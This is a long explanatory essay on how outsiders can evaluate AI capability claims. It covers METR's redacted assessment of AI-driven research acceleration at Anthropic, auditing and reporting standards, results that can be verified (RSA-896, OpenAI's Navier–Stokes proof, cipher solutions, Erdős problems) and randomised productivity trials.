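Control over publication matters at least as much as money. METR did its early work on GPT-4 and Claude under non-disclosure agreements, so it had no right to tell outsiders what it found. In *Clarifying METR’s Auditing Role*, METR asked people not to call that work an audit. It had better terms for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave it access to their most capable internal models, and METR could tell readers that, except where it noted otherwise, the companies had removed nothing important to its conclusions.

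### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR got its deepest access for a study of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research, published on 5 November 2026. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the work ran from 12 August to 29 October and took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff. METR held about fifteen interviews and reviewed data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) adds that Anthropic could decline individual requests, though METR got more than it had expected. METR neither requested nor received access to the unreleased models.

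Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. This conclusion applies to well-specified tasks, where software or a language model can grade the results. The benchmark evidence came from AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index.

| Basis of the estimate | Multiple of the earlier rate |
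|---|---|
| METR's overall judgement | About 2, though 1.3 or 3 would not surprise it |
| AECI, main analysis | 1.9 (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| AECI, other ways of doing the analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| AECI, with models from all developers | 1.4 |

The interval in the main analysis covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, not the uncertainty from the choice of models or the assumptions behind the index. METR thought that most of the alternatives fitted the data about equally well, so the range from 1.1 to 2.9 is a better guide to what the benchmarks can support. METR offered two explanations for the lower figure of 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated its progress, which would make the later rise look too steep, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

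Mowshowitz points out that someone with data from only the public models could see a single jump when Mythos arrived and otherwise no change of pace. The data from unreleased internal models makes a lasting change of pace more plausible.

METR confidently ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause of the acceleration. It thought factors other than AI had probably played a large part in late 2025, but guessed that by October 2026 AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration. If the pace had doubled and AI supplied 80% of the increase, Anthropic's pace without AI's help would have been about 1.2 times its old pace.

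The interviews suggest how AI might have this effect, but the interviewees didn't all agree. One researcher told METR that people used to skip experiments that took a day or two to set up, and now tried far more ideas. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor. In informal polls, staff said the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work, which METR treated as very loose evidence. Neither these polls nor the eightfold rise in daily code output that Kwa (2026) analyses can show how fast the models are improving, because a researcher who works much faster may still have to wait for a training run. METR also understood that AI could not yet contribute very significantly to the most important parts of training without people.

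METR could also compare Anthropic's public account with its private one, which nobody could have done by testing Claude from outside. According to Brinsa, Anthropic's public report in August described a considerable speed-up from AI that fell short of doubling, while the private version put the central estimate just below two. In the private version, Anthropic considered this estimate more likely too high than too low, but thought the true figure could plausibly be above two. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 times from one of the private indicators. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that METR judged the public document to have understated the acceleration overall. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's models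 of 15 July was low, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

### What readers can infer from withheld evidence

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) opens with a notice that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR had negotiated the right to disclose this. It also published a table of what it could and couldn't discuss. The removed material includes estimates of algorithmic progress and details of possible bottlenecks. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other AI developers move faster. Brinsa reports that Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check.

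The redactions weaken some findings more than others. Readers have the AECI estimates and their ranges as evidence for the doubling, though the scores come from Anthropic. They have almost nothing to support the 80% figure because, as Cotra notes, Anthropic removed METR's reasons for attributing the acceleration to AI. Mowshowitz notes the same problem with METR's finding that no clear bottleneck would prevent further acceleration. Readers therefore have better grounds for confidence about the pace than about its cause or its future.

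Where the evidence is missing, a reader has to rely on METR's report and ask how likely METR would be to make it if the claim were false. Suppose, for illustration, that METR would report a doubling 70% of the time if it had happened and 15% of the time if it had not. The likelihood ratio would be 4.7, enough to raise a reader's belief in the doubling from 50% to 82%.

But the reader may think there is a one-in-five chance that something else decided the answer, such as which records Anthropic showed METR or METR's wish to be invited back. Suppose that in such a case METR would report a doubling half the time, whatever the truth. The likelihood ratio then falls to 3 and the reader's belief to 75%. Even if METR otherwise made no mistakes, the reader's belief could reach only 90%. More assessments on the same terms wouldn't help much, because they would share the same weakness.

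Several facts bear on how large that doubt should be. METR had sole control of its conclusions and published some that Anthropic can't have welcomed, such as the finding about its August report. The result also surprised some of METR's own staff. Mowshowitz writes that one of them, Ryan Greenblatt, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. But the doubling was not clearly bad news for a company about to sell shares to the public. Midway through the study, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing between capabilities and safety. METR acknowledged that it could lose future access by criticising redactions. It also disclosed that one team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and that a colleague without this conflict had reviewed that person's work.

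In September, before the assessment came out, Gyges (2026) argued in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not, because METR has too few staff, Anthropic can revoke its access at will, and METR's social ties to AI companies would disqualify a financial auditor. METR acknowledges that some of its staff have strong ties of this kind. These are good reasons not to regard METR as a regulator, since it can't compel Anthropic to do anything, but weaker reasons to reject a particular finding, especially one that embarrassed the company.

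METR found the hidden evidence the most informative, but also said that much of it had several plausible interpretations. So even the full text might leave outsiders as divided about the size of the speed-up as METR's own team was.

A reader independent of both METR and Anthropic, if given the full text, could at least check whether METR's reasons support its conclusions. Mowshowitz backs a suggestion that Congress subpoena Anthropic for the full text. However, every organisation that holds a company's secrets is another target for thieves. METR (2026) reported that in March attackers stole one of its keys for using public models, and that in May attackers probed its systems. It believes neither incident exposed sensitive information.

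### Epoch AI's review of Claude Mythos Preview

When Anthropic restricted access to Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, citing the model's hacking ability, sceptics suspected the company was exaggerating. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026) examined the claim using public evidence. It distinguished finding weaknesses in software from working out how to exploit known ones, two abilities that Anthropic had mentioned together.

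The review confirmed a large improvement in exploiting known weaknesses. Epoch AI combined about fifteen hacking benchmarks into one index and found Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% interval from 3 to 13 months. The review also explained why some people had thought OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was just as good. Some testers had used an early version of Mythos Preview, weaker than the one Anthropic later gave its partners, and models were already scoring near the maximum on several of the benchmarks.

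The evidence on finding weaknesses was less clear. Across 21 organisations, the number of serious weaknesses recorded in May was 262% above the 2025 baseline. But Anthropic had offered its partners up to $100 million in credits to search their software, so the increase may have come from a better model or from more searching. In curl, a heavily audited program that several AI tools had already scanned, Mythos Preview found one minor weakness and raised four false alarms. Epoch AI concluded that earlier models were already very good at this work, and that the main improvements were probably fewer false alarms and better judgement of which weaknesses mattered.

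Public evidence isn't always independent. Some of the scores Epoch AI used came from Anthropic's and OpenAI's own documents, and it could not confirm the details of one security company's private test. Its analysis also depended on Anthropic having let AISI and others use the model. But readers can see Epoch AI's assumptions and try different ones. For example, Epoch AI treated 65% as the highest achievable score on one benchmark because many of the tasks were probably impossible, and it reports that any ceiling of at least 50% gives much the same result. Someone who doubts METR's 80% figure can't check it this way. However, Epoch AI could not have used public evidence to study how Anthropic's staff do research.

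### Auditors and their funding

Some researchers want independent auditors to run every benchmark that a company features when it launches a model. The company would hand over the model at least a week before release. The auditor would test it with a standard harness, could also run the company's own, and would publish the results at launch.

This would make scores easier to compare. Anthropic tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 489 of the 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified, while OpenAI tested several of its models on 477. A model that solves 80% of those 477 would score between 76.3% and 80.9% on the full set, depending on how many of the other 23 it solved. That 4.6-point range is almost as large as the amount the best score rose in the benchmark's last six months as a leading measure.

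An auditor would still need to know that the model it tested is the one the company releases. Unlike a crash-test laboratory, which can buy a car from a dealer, an auditor can't buy an unreleased model, so it would have to repeat some tests after launch. Testing would also be expensive, since companies feature so many benchmarks and a single run of ARC-AGI-3 can cost tens of thousands of dollars.

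The most serious objection to having auditors repeat companies' tests is that the companies would still choose the tests, so an auditor could confirm a flattering selection of results. Epoch AI's GPQA comparison also suggests that the scores companies publish are already roughly accurate. Auditors could therefore do more good by running a fixed set of tests or by making companies name their tests in advance.

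Supporters of such auditors propose protecting them from pressure by combining company, government and donor money. No company would have a seat on the auditor's board, and the auditor could survive the loss of any one funder. Companies would share the cost, but an auditor that takes their money has a reason to keep them happy. Financial auditing has the same problem, because companies pay their own auditors. In 2002, after a series of scandals, the United States created a public board to oversee these auditors.

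Mixed funding also doesn't solve the problem of access, because an evaluator with ten funders still needs Anthropic's consent to read Anthropic's records. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that evaluators should hold no equity in the companies they assess, and notes that Anthropic has signed a White House accord in which companies pledge to work with outside evaluators. A legal right of entry would make evaluators less dependent on companies' goodwill than a pledge does, but it would also give the government more control over who gets in and what they look for.

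### Results for each question and common reporting

Companies and testers usually publish only an average score. Researchers from Johns Hopkins, Stanford and other institutions argue in *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) that companies and testers should also release each question, the test conditions, the model's answer and its mark. The researchers have collected more than 10.7 million answers from 444 models in an archive called OpenEval. Outsiders can use this kind of data to look for wrong answer keys and for signs that a model has memorised the answers.

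Outside testers who have the marks for each question can also compare models much more precisely. Suppose two models score 85% and 82% on the same 1,000 questions. Anyone who has only the averages must treat the scores as two separate samples, which gives the 3-point difference a standard error of about 1.7 points, too large to rule out luck. But suppose the marks for each question show that the models got different results on only 50 questions, and that the better model was right on 40 of them. The standard error then falls to 0.7 points, so luck in the choice of questions is a very unlikely explanation for the difference.

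One objection is that publishing the questions makes them useless for testing later models. The researchers consider this and the extra work for testers, and argue that both problems are manageable compared with the harm from poorly supported claims. For hidden tests, one compromise is to publish the marks under code numbers and keep the questions secret until the test is retired. Readers could make the comparison above from the marks alone, but they couldn't check the answer key for errors. Some material should probably stay private even after the test is retired, such as working attacks that a model produced in a hacking test. Companies may also object that rivals could train on their models' answers.

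An easier step is for companies to agree on what to report with every score, including at least the number of questions and attempts, the harness, the reasoning effort and the computing budget. This needs no new institution and would have made the difference between 477 and 489 problems obvious. A stricter standard, requiring everyone to use the same settings, would make scores easier to compare but could handicap some models more than others, as ARC-AGI-3's standard harness probably did. Any standard would need updating as models change, so testers would have to re-run older models or mark their scores as not comparable.

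These standards could also require evaluators to publish a table like METR's, listing the kinds of evidence they saw but could not describe and the conclusions that depended on it. Readers still couldn't check those conclusions, but they would know which ones they were taking on trust.

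## Results that anyone can check

Readers can't fully check METR's findings about Anthropic, because Anthropic has withheld much of the evidence. Some AI results avoid this problem because they come with everything needed to check them. If someone announces the factors of a large number, anyone can multiply them together. If someone publishes a proof in a computer-readable language, anyone can run the program that checks it. These checks work even if the person reporting the result is dishonest or works for a company that sells AI.

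These checks cover only the result itself. They can't show how much people guided the AI system, what the work cost, how many attempts failed or where the main idea came from. So any claim that a system worked *autonomously*, meaning with little human direction, still depends on trusting whoever reports it.

### Factoring a large number

Someone who wants to factor 8,633 can divide it by 2, 3, 5 and each later prime in turn. The first 23 primes leave a remainder, and the 24th, 89, divides it exactly to give 97. Checking the answer takes one multiplication, 89 × 97 = 8,633. The search takes far longer with larger numbers, while the check stays easy. RSA, a widely used encryption method, relies on this difference.

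On 19 September 2026 Stephen Weis of Anthropic factored RSA-896, a 270-digit number that is 896 bits long in binary. It is one of the numbers in a factoring challenge that the company RSA Security started in 1991. Someone else had fixed the number years earlier, so Weis could not have faked the result by multiplying two primes he had picked.

*RSA-896* (Weis, 2026) gives two 135-digit factors of the number RSA-896. A pocket calculator can check parts of the answer. The factors end in 919 and 489, and 919 × 489 = 449,391, which has the same last three digits as RSA-896. They begin with 6366 and 6472, and 6.366 × 6.472 is about 41.20, which matches the number's first four digits, 4120. A careful forger could get both ends right, so a full check requires multiplying the complete factors, which takes a computer a tiny fraction of a second.

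Because this check is easy, a claim that comes without factors deserves suspicion. *Scientist claims to have broken RSA 2048, is this for real?* (2023), a discussion on a NIST mailing list, includes advice to ignore anyone who claims to be able to break 2,048-bit RSA without offering factors or similar proof.

The factors are much weaker evidence about Claude. *Can AI Crack RSA Encryption?* (Eisele, 2026) reports that Weis used Claude to adapt existing factoring software to run on GPUs, the chips used for AI. The computation took ten days and about 30 GPU-years, equivalent to 30 chips running for a year. But the factors would be just as valid if Weis had written all the software himself, so their likelihood ratio is close to 1 as evidence that Claude can do such work with little help. Any further evidence for that claim depends on the account of Weis, who works for Claude's maker.

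The timing gives his account some support. The previous record, RSA-250, was set in 2020 and took roughly 2,700 core-years on ordinary processors. Then two new records were set 16 days apart. *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (Ivezic, 2026) credits AI coding agents with a part in both. Agents probably made the engineering easier, although access to thousands of idle GPUs must also have helped. The anonymous site *Is RSA broken?* (2026) calls the year's records "faster engineering, not a math break".

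Eric Lu, an engineer at the AI company Cognition, set the earlier of the two records by posting a 130-digit number that divides RSA-260. Anyone could confirm this at once, but Scientific American's *Was this record-setting encryption crack a fluke—or the new normal?* reported that Lu had seemingly used no AI. His only explanation had been "good old paper and pencil", probably as a joke, when he had actually used Devin, Cognition's coding agent. He later estimated that the computing was worth about $400,000 at market prices, but said that it had cost nothing extra because the chips were idle. Honest reports of what the same run cost can therefore differ widely.

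### What a proof checker guarantees

Mathematicians usually write proofs for other people, who have to fill in small steps and sometimes miss errors. In Lean, a programming language for mathematics, the author states the theorem formally and supplies every step. A program called the kernel checks that each step follows from Lean's axioms or from results it has already checked. An AI system may produce thousands of wrong proofs before it finds a right one, but the kernel will reject the wrong ones. The kernel is small enough for experts to inspect closely, and programmers have written independent versions to check the same proofs.

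If a proof assistant's kernel accepts a proof, and the author has added no axioms, then the formal statement has been proved to about as high a standard as mathematics offers. But the kernel can't check whether the formal statement matches the author's English description of it.

Goldbach's conjecture, for example, is that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. Suppose someone translates it into Lean but mistakenly defines "prime" so that every odd number counts. The conjecture then has a one-line proof, because any even number n is the sum of 1 and n − 1, which are both odd. The kernel would correctly accept this proof, but Goldbach's conjecture would remain unproved. Lean's own conventions can also change the meaning of a formula copied from a textbook. When Lean subtracts 5 from 3 using only the whole numbers from 0 upwards, the answer is 0.

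People therefore have to read the formal statement and every definition it uses. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* calls this the crucial part of the checking that humans must still do. It is usually far less work than reading the proof.

### OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids such as water and air move. For about 90 years, mathematicians did not know whether the equations allow a smoothly moving fluid in three dimensions to reach infinite speed in a finite time, which they call *blowup*. In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute made the question one of its seven Millennium Prize Problems, each worth $1 million. On 8 September 2026 OpenAI published a proof that blowup can happen, with a version in Lean.

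Smithsonian Magazine's *AI May Have Solved a Longstanding Math Problem With a Million-Dollar Prize* (2026) describes the Navier–Stokes problem, in its simplest terms, as a yes-or-no question. The official version has four statements, A to D, and a proof of any one of them solves the problem. Under A and B, a fluid with no outside force always stays smooth. Under C and D, which allow a smooth outside force, a fluid can break down. According to OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), the company's system proved C and D.

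The proof therefore solved the prize problem but left open whether blowup can happen without an outside force. On 20 November Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic released a heavily AI-assisted proof that it can, as the mathematician Terence Tao described in a blog post that month.

OpenAI's result is extremely strong evidence that AI systems can prove major new theorems under human direction. Nobody had published a proof for the model to memorise, and skilled mathematicians had failed to find one for decades. Charles Fefferman, who wrote the official description of the problem, told Quanta Magazine he was thrilled that it was solved.

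OpenAI acknowledges that its staff gave the agents a good deal of direction. Staff set an unreleased model to work on every open Millennium problem and a few others, and gave different versions of the Navier–Stokes problem to separate groups of agents. After about 100 agents solved a related problem about the Euler equations, which describe fluids without viscosity (internal friction), staff moved agents from the other Millennium problems to Navier–Stokes and gave them the Euler solution. They also used Codex to collect the best ideas from each group and share them with the others. A group of about 10,000 agents found the proof about 88 hours after the effort began, and GPT-6 Astra took another 17 hours to put it into Lean and check it.

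The account also gives some idea of how much work went into problems the agents did not solve. They produced about 300 billion tokens (small pieces of text) across all the problems, of which 130 billion went into Navier–Stokes. OpenAI announced no solution to any other Millennium problem that day, but this is weak evidence that the model couldn't solve them, because staff had moved the agents off those problems. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI put the computing cost at several million dollars. In The New York Times' *OpenAI says it solved Navier-Stokes Millennium Problem in 88 hours*, his colleague Noam Brown called it a "very expensive process" but noted that such costs tend to fall.

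The general approach came from Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, two mathematicians in Spain, who had developed a way to build a blowup from an infinite series of layers, each of which is well behaved. Their method needed an outside force that was not smooth enough for the prize problem. The agents, which could read a stored copy of the internet, built on their method by finding a way to make the force smooth, which was a very hard step.

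### The dispute over credit

Buckmaster and Alpöge had been working on the same approach for about a year, using both Anthropic's and OpenAI's models. By 22 August they had a Lean-checked proof of blowup for the Euler equations with an outside force. According to Scientific American's *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy*, Buckmaster alleges that OpenAI heard about their progress and then adopted their method. Quanta Magazine reports that his statement appears to suggest that OpenAI's researchers or agents may have had access to the work the pair did with OpenAI's models.

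OpenAI agrees that it started after hearing a rumour, which it later connected with Buckmaster and Alpöge. It says that neither its researchers nor its agents saw any of the pair's work before they released it. It acknowledges that they were first to prove blowup for Euler with a force, and says that it offered them a joint announcement and access to all its prompts. Bubeck said that OpenAI's Euler proof, which needs no outside force, used completely different methods. The Navier–Stokes proof followed a method similar to the pair's.

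OpenAI also wrote that "de-identified data" from the pair's use of its products was unlikely to have helped improve its models, but that it could not rule this out. Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* (2026) reports the firmer claim that Buckmaster's prompts to OpenAI's coding tool in the preceding two months could not have influenced the model. Both statements can be true, because the firmer one covers only one product over two months.

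The similar method is weak evidence of copying, because everyone involved could read Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa's papers. But the rumour almost certainly helped OpenAI, since it suggested that a problem nobody had solved in decades might now be solvable. Outsiders can't tell whether anything more than a rumour reached the model, because they can't inspect the training records and logs. If the pair's ideas did reach it, the model deserves less credit for originality, though it would still have had to finish a proof that they had not.

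Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) notes that the controversy may also leave researchers unsure whether they can safely use AI companies' tools on unpublished discoveries.

### Historical ciphers

In autumn 2026 people used general-purpose models to read dozens of old messages that nobody had been able to decipher. AFP's *‘Mixed feelings’: AI cracks centuries-old ciphers* (2026) reports that the engineer Carter Church used GPT-6 Astra to decode an 1809 letter to one of Napoleon's generals in six hours.

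To check a decoded message, a reader applies the proposed key and sees whether sensible text comes out. This is convincing only if the message is long enough, because a short one can be turned into many different sentences. In 1949 Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, gave a formula for the length at which only one sensible reading is likely to remain:

length needed ≈ log₂(number of possible keys) / redundancy per letter

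*Redundancy* measures how predictable a language is, and for English it is about 3.2 bits per letter. A cipher that replaces each letter of the alphabet with another has about 4 × 10²⁶ possible keys, or 88 bits, so about 28 letters are enough to determine the key. A key that turns a full page into good English is therefore almost certainly right. Many historical ciphers also have special symbols for names and common words, and the meaning of a symbol that appears only once may be impossible to confirm.

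Language models can write plausible prose in the style of a historical period, so a fluent translation of an enciphered text is poor evidence without the key. With the key, anyone who reads the language can test the translation, although this takes more judgement than checking a factorisation by multiplying the two factors.

Satoshi Tomokiyo, who keeps an online list of unsolved ciphers, told AFP in October that AI had helped people crack most of the list since mid-September. His list is better evidence than one solved letter or a collection of success stories, which could leave out many failures. He chose the ciphers because they were unsolved, not because a model had solved them.

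| Result | What outsiders can confirm | What they have to take on trust |
|---|---|---|
| RSA-896 | The factors multiply to give the challenge number | How much of the work Claude did, the computing used and any failed runs |
| Navier–Stokes | The formal statement matches the prize problem, and its proof is valid | How far staff guided the agents, the cost, the failed attempts and whether the pair's unpublished work played any part |
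| The 1809 letter | The key gives sensible text throughout | The six hours, Church's hints, any failed attempts and whether the model had already seen a solution |

### Anthropic's enzyme system

Biological discoveries are harder to check. In September 2026 Anthropic said that about 950 Claude agents had searched DNA databases for 21 hours and found a new enzyme system resembling CRISPR, the bacterial defence system that scientists adapted for editing genes. Other biologists can judge the resemblance from the same DNA sequences. But someone has to test the enzymes in a laboratory to learn what they do, and in early October nobody yet knew.

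It was also unclear whether the discovery was new. In CNN's *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* (2026), Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who did doctoral research at the University of Copenhagen, called it "essentially the same finding" as unpublished work that the Copenhagen team had shared with Claude. Mestre did not accuse Anthropic of deliberate copying. He thought it more likely that people had a larger role in guiding the search than Anthropic suggested. In The New York Times' *Did Anthropic's AI really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026), Anthropic said that it did not train Claude on users' conversations and that its biology team can't read them.

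If the two groups did reach the same finding independently, the enzyme system is more likely to be real. That would also mean people could find the system without 950 agents, although the agents may have been much faster. Mestre's doubt about human guidance is harder to resolve. A few well-chosen instructions from an expert could greatly narrow a search, and only Anthropic has the full record of what its staff told the agents.

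### The Erdős problems

A result can be correct without being new. In October 2025, Kevin Weil, then an OpenAI vice-president, announced in a post that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten previously unsolved problems posed by the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős. Thomas Bloom, a mathematician who runs a website that tracks more than a thousand Erdős problems, called this "a dramatic misrepresentation". His site listed a problem as open if he did not personally know of a solution, and GPT-5 had found solutions in papers that he had missed. Weil deleted the post.

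Finding forgotten papers is useful, but it is evidence that a model can search the literature, not that it can do original mathematics. A proof checker would not have caught the mistake of treating found solutions as new ones, because the solutions were presumably correct.

AI systems soon began to solve some of these problems themselves. In January 2026 people using GPT-5.2 and Aristotle, a system from the company Harmonic, produced a Lean-checked solution to problem 728. Tao judged that AI had solved it more or less autonomously, after some feedback on an earlier attempt. In May OpenAI announced that a general-purpose model had disproved Erdős's 1946 conjecture about how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. This time outside mathematicians, including Bloom, had checked the proof.

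These successes don't show how often the systems fail. Feng and colleagues (2026) gave a better idea of that in *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini*. They ran a Google DeepMind system on 700 problems that Bloom's site listed as open. Of the 200 candidate solutions that experts graded, 137 were fundamentally wrong. Another 50 were technically correct but answered a reading of the problem that Erdős had not intended, much like the faulty version of Goldbach's conjecture. Of the remaining 13, eight were for problems already solved in the literature and five seemed to be new. The study is nearly a year old, so its success rate is weak evidence about current models. But if the team had announced only the five new solutions, readers would not have known how many other attempts the system had made.

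### Solving problems and understanding them

Three days after OpenAI published its Navier–Stokes proof, Tao and 24 other winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, published *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (2026), which argued that AI companies harm the field by treating famous problems as a benchmark. They accepted that AI can now solve major problems, but argued that solving famous ones is only a proxy for the real goal of mathematics, which is understanding.

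In the past the proxy worked fairly well, because people who solved a famous problem usually had to understand something new and then explained it to others. AI can produce a solution without that understanding or explanation. Quanta Magazine quotes the statement announcing the pair's results, in which Buckmaster wrote that the first AI-generated proof Alpöge sent him was "the most horrendous I have ever read" and apologised that one of the papers they were releasing could only be described as "AI slop". The pair had wanted time to write a more elegant account, but hurried after word of their work reached OpenAI.

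The medallists' objection is mainly about what mathematics is for, and it does little to weaken these results as evidence of capability. A system that could not do advanced mathematics would have almost no chance of proving a theorem that experts had failed to prove for decades, even with an ugly proof that taught mathematicians very little.

Their objection matters more when someone cites the proof to show that AI understands mathematics or can replace mathematicians. Better evidence for those claims would be a model that explained its proof well enough for other people to use the ideas on new problems, or that posed questions mathematicians found worth pursuing. People would have to judge both, because a proof checker can't test for either.

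## What happens when the systems are put to work

The Navier–Stokes proof cost several million dollars in computing, and OpenAI's staff directed the work, so it is poor evidence of what an accountant or a web designer gains from an AI subscription. *Deployed outcomes* are more direct evidence. These are measured effects of an AI system in real use, such as hours saved or work that a client accepted. They seem more convincing than any test, because real jobs include the awkward parts that test-writers leave out, and a firm loses money if it wrongly believes a useless tool is helping.

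Results from deployed systems are also hard to interpret, because they depend on more than the model's capability. If a company buys an AI system and its output doesn't rise, the model may be too weak, or staff may be ignoring it, using it badly, or losing the time it saves while they wait for a manager's approval. Price matters too. Anthropic's *What work can robots do?* (2026) estimates that robots can already do three-quarters of physical job tasks in the United States, though mostly in limited settings, but are cheap enough to compete with people on only 0.3% of job tasks. If robot prices keep falling as they have in the past, that share will take 40 years to reach 10%. Judging robots only by how many are at work would therefore badly underestimate what they can do.

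The effects of using AI also take time to appear, so a careful study often describes models that most people have stopped using. The most serious difficulty is that nobody can observe what would have happened without AI. A company that adopts AI and then grows faster might have grown faster anyway, since well-run firms tend to adopt new tools early.

### METR's trial of early 2025

A randomised trial can supply the missing comparison between work done with and without AI. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, recruited 16 programmers for METR. The programmers listed 246 real, outstanding jobs on open-source projects they knew well, and a simulated coin toss decided whether they could use AI on each one. They defined every job before the toss, so using AI to write longer code or split one job into several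 couldn't improve the result.

Jobs took 19% longer when the programmers could use AI. They had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they believed it had cut it by 20%. Outside experts had also predicted savings, with economists estimating 39% and machine-learning specialists 38%.

The slowdown applies to a narrow case. The programmers had worked on their projects for five years on average, and the projects were large, with strict standards for new code. They mostly used Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet through the code editor Cursor, which fewer than half of them had tried before. Becker and colleagues examined 20 possible reasons for the slowdown and found evidence that five of them contributed.

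Those models are long out of date, so the 19% is almost no evidence about current ones. The finding about perception is less dated. Logging the minutes spent on a job is fairly easy, but judging how long the same job would have taken without AI is much harder, and these programmers were wrong even about whether AI had made them faster or slower. A sincere report that AI has doubled someone's speed is therefore weak evidence that it has.

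### The follow-up and the missing tasks

METR (2026) began a second trial in August 2025, with newer AI tools and 57 developers working on more than 800 tasks. Ten of the developers had taken part in the first trial. The results are changes in working time, so a minus sign means the work took less time with AI. The last column converts them to speed.

| Group | Change in time with AI | Range | Speed compared with no AI |
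|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2025, 16 developers | +19% | +2% to +39% | 0.84 times |
| Late 2025, 10 returning developers | −18% | −38% to +9% | 1.22 times |
| Late 2025, 47 new developers | −4% | −15% to +9% | 1.04 times |

Both of the later ranges include zero, so these figures alone are compatible with AI making no difference. But METR considers them unreliable, mainly because the developers who gained most from AI were the most likely to be missing. More people than before refused to take part because they would have to do half their tasks without AI. Among those who did take part, 30% to 50% said they had held back some tasks for the same reason. One admitted to avoiding tasks that would take two hours with AI and 20 without it. Another completed none of the tasks that the coin toss assigned to be done without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made people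 less willing to accept the rules.

Suppose a developer's tasks would all take equally long by hand, and AI cuts the time by 5% on half of them and by 50% on the other half. The true overall saving is 27.5%. If the developer keeps four-fifths of the tasks where AI helps most out of the trial, the trial will find a saving of only 12.5%, even though every recorded time is accurate.

In *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, the pseudonymous analyst TFD (2026) looked for signs of this in the published data. The speed-up was 6% overall, 12% on tasks where developers had expected AI to save at least an hour, and 25% for the developer who seemed to gain most. TFD then assumed that half of the tasks and developers were missing and that the missing ones resembled the high end of those recorded, which gave a speed-up of about 20%. The true speed-up could be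 lower, because METR thinks that a smaller share was missing, or higher, because the missing tasks could have had far larger gains than any in the data.

METR concluded that AI probably helped developers more in early 2026 than a year before, but that its data were very weak evidence of how much more. Measuring the size of the benefit will get harder as models improve, because fewer people will agree to work without them. METR's later pilot avoided this problem by giving everyone an AI and comparing Claude Fable 5 with Opus 4.6 on one fixed task. This design can measure how much more a new model helps than an old one, but not how much either helps compared with working without AI.

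### What workers believe they gain

METR also surveyed 349 software engineers, researchers, founders and other technical workers between February and April 2026. It asked separately about speed, meaning how much faster people finish the tasks they do with AI, and value, meaning how much more useful their work is overall. The two can differ a lot. A researcher might use AI to build an interactive dashboard in an hour instead of a week, but the project may hardly need a dashboard.

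The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. Estimates of value were lower, with medians between 1.4 and 2 times depending on how METR worded the question. Looking back, respondents also thought AI had made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025. That month fell within the first trial, in which AI slowed people down. Both findings can be true, since the survey covered different people doing different work, but the mismatch is some reason to discount the survey answers.

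The reported gains may also be too high because only about 2% of the people METR emailed replied, and enthusiasts may have been more likely to do so. METR looked closely at seven people whose answers included gains of tenfold or more. It could inspect the public work of two of them, and was confident that both had overstated the increase. METR's own staff reported the smallest gains of any group. Knowing about the earlier trial may have made them more realistic, or may have led them to overcorrect.

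A survey is still better than nothing for questions that are hard to test in trials, and METR considers averages of this size plausible. Surveying the same people each year would also help, because if they exaggerated by the same amount each time, the trend would still be roughly right, as with METR's time horizons.

### Counting code

Company records avoid the problem of memory, but they usually count output, not its value. Anthropic reported that in the second quarter of 2026 its contributors merged eight times as much code per day as in 2021 to 2024. METR's Thomas Kwa used a standard economic model to estimate what this implied about researchers' total output. In the simplest version:

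gain in output = (gain in code)^(share of time spent coding)

If researchers used to spend half their time coding, and AI helps with nothing else, an eightfold gain in code multiplies their output by 8^0.5, or about 2.8. Kwa found that this result hardly changes if code and other work are easier or harder to substitute for each other. It does change with the share of time spent coding, which he fixed at half for simplicity. A share of 30% would multiply output by about 1.9, and a share of 70% by about 4.3.

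The calculation also assumes that a line of code is worth as much as it used to be. In METR's first trial, developers wrote perhaps 1.8 times as much code for a task when they could use AI, although the uncertainty was large. If Anthropic's code is longer by the same factor, the true gain in code is about 4.4 times and the gain in output about 2.1. Researchers may also be writing code that they would never have bothered to write by hand, because it is now easy or fun to produce. Kwa allows for such effects and puts the gain at about 2.5 times, but notes that others at METR disagree. The eightfold figure is good evidence that AI has changed how Anthropic's staff work, but using it to estimate how much more research they complete depends mostly on assumptions that outsiders can't check.

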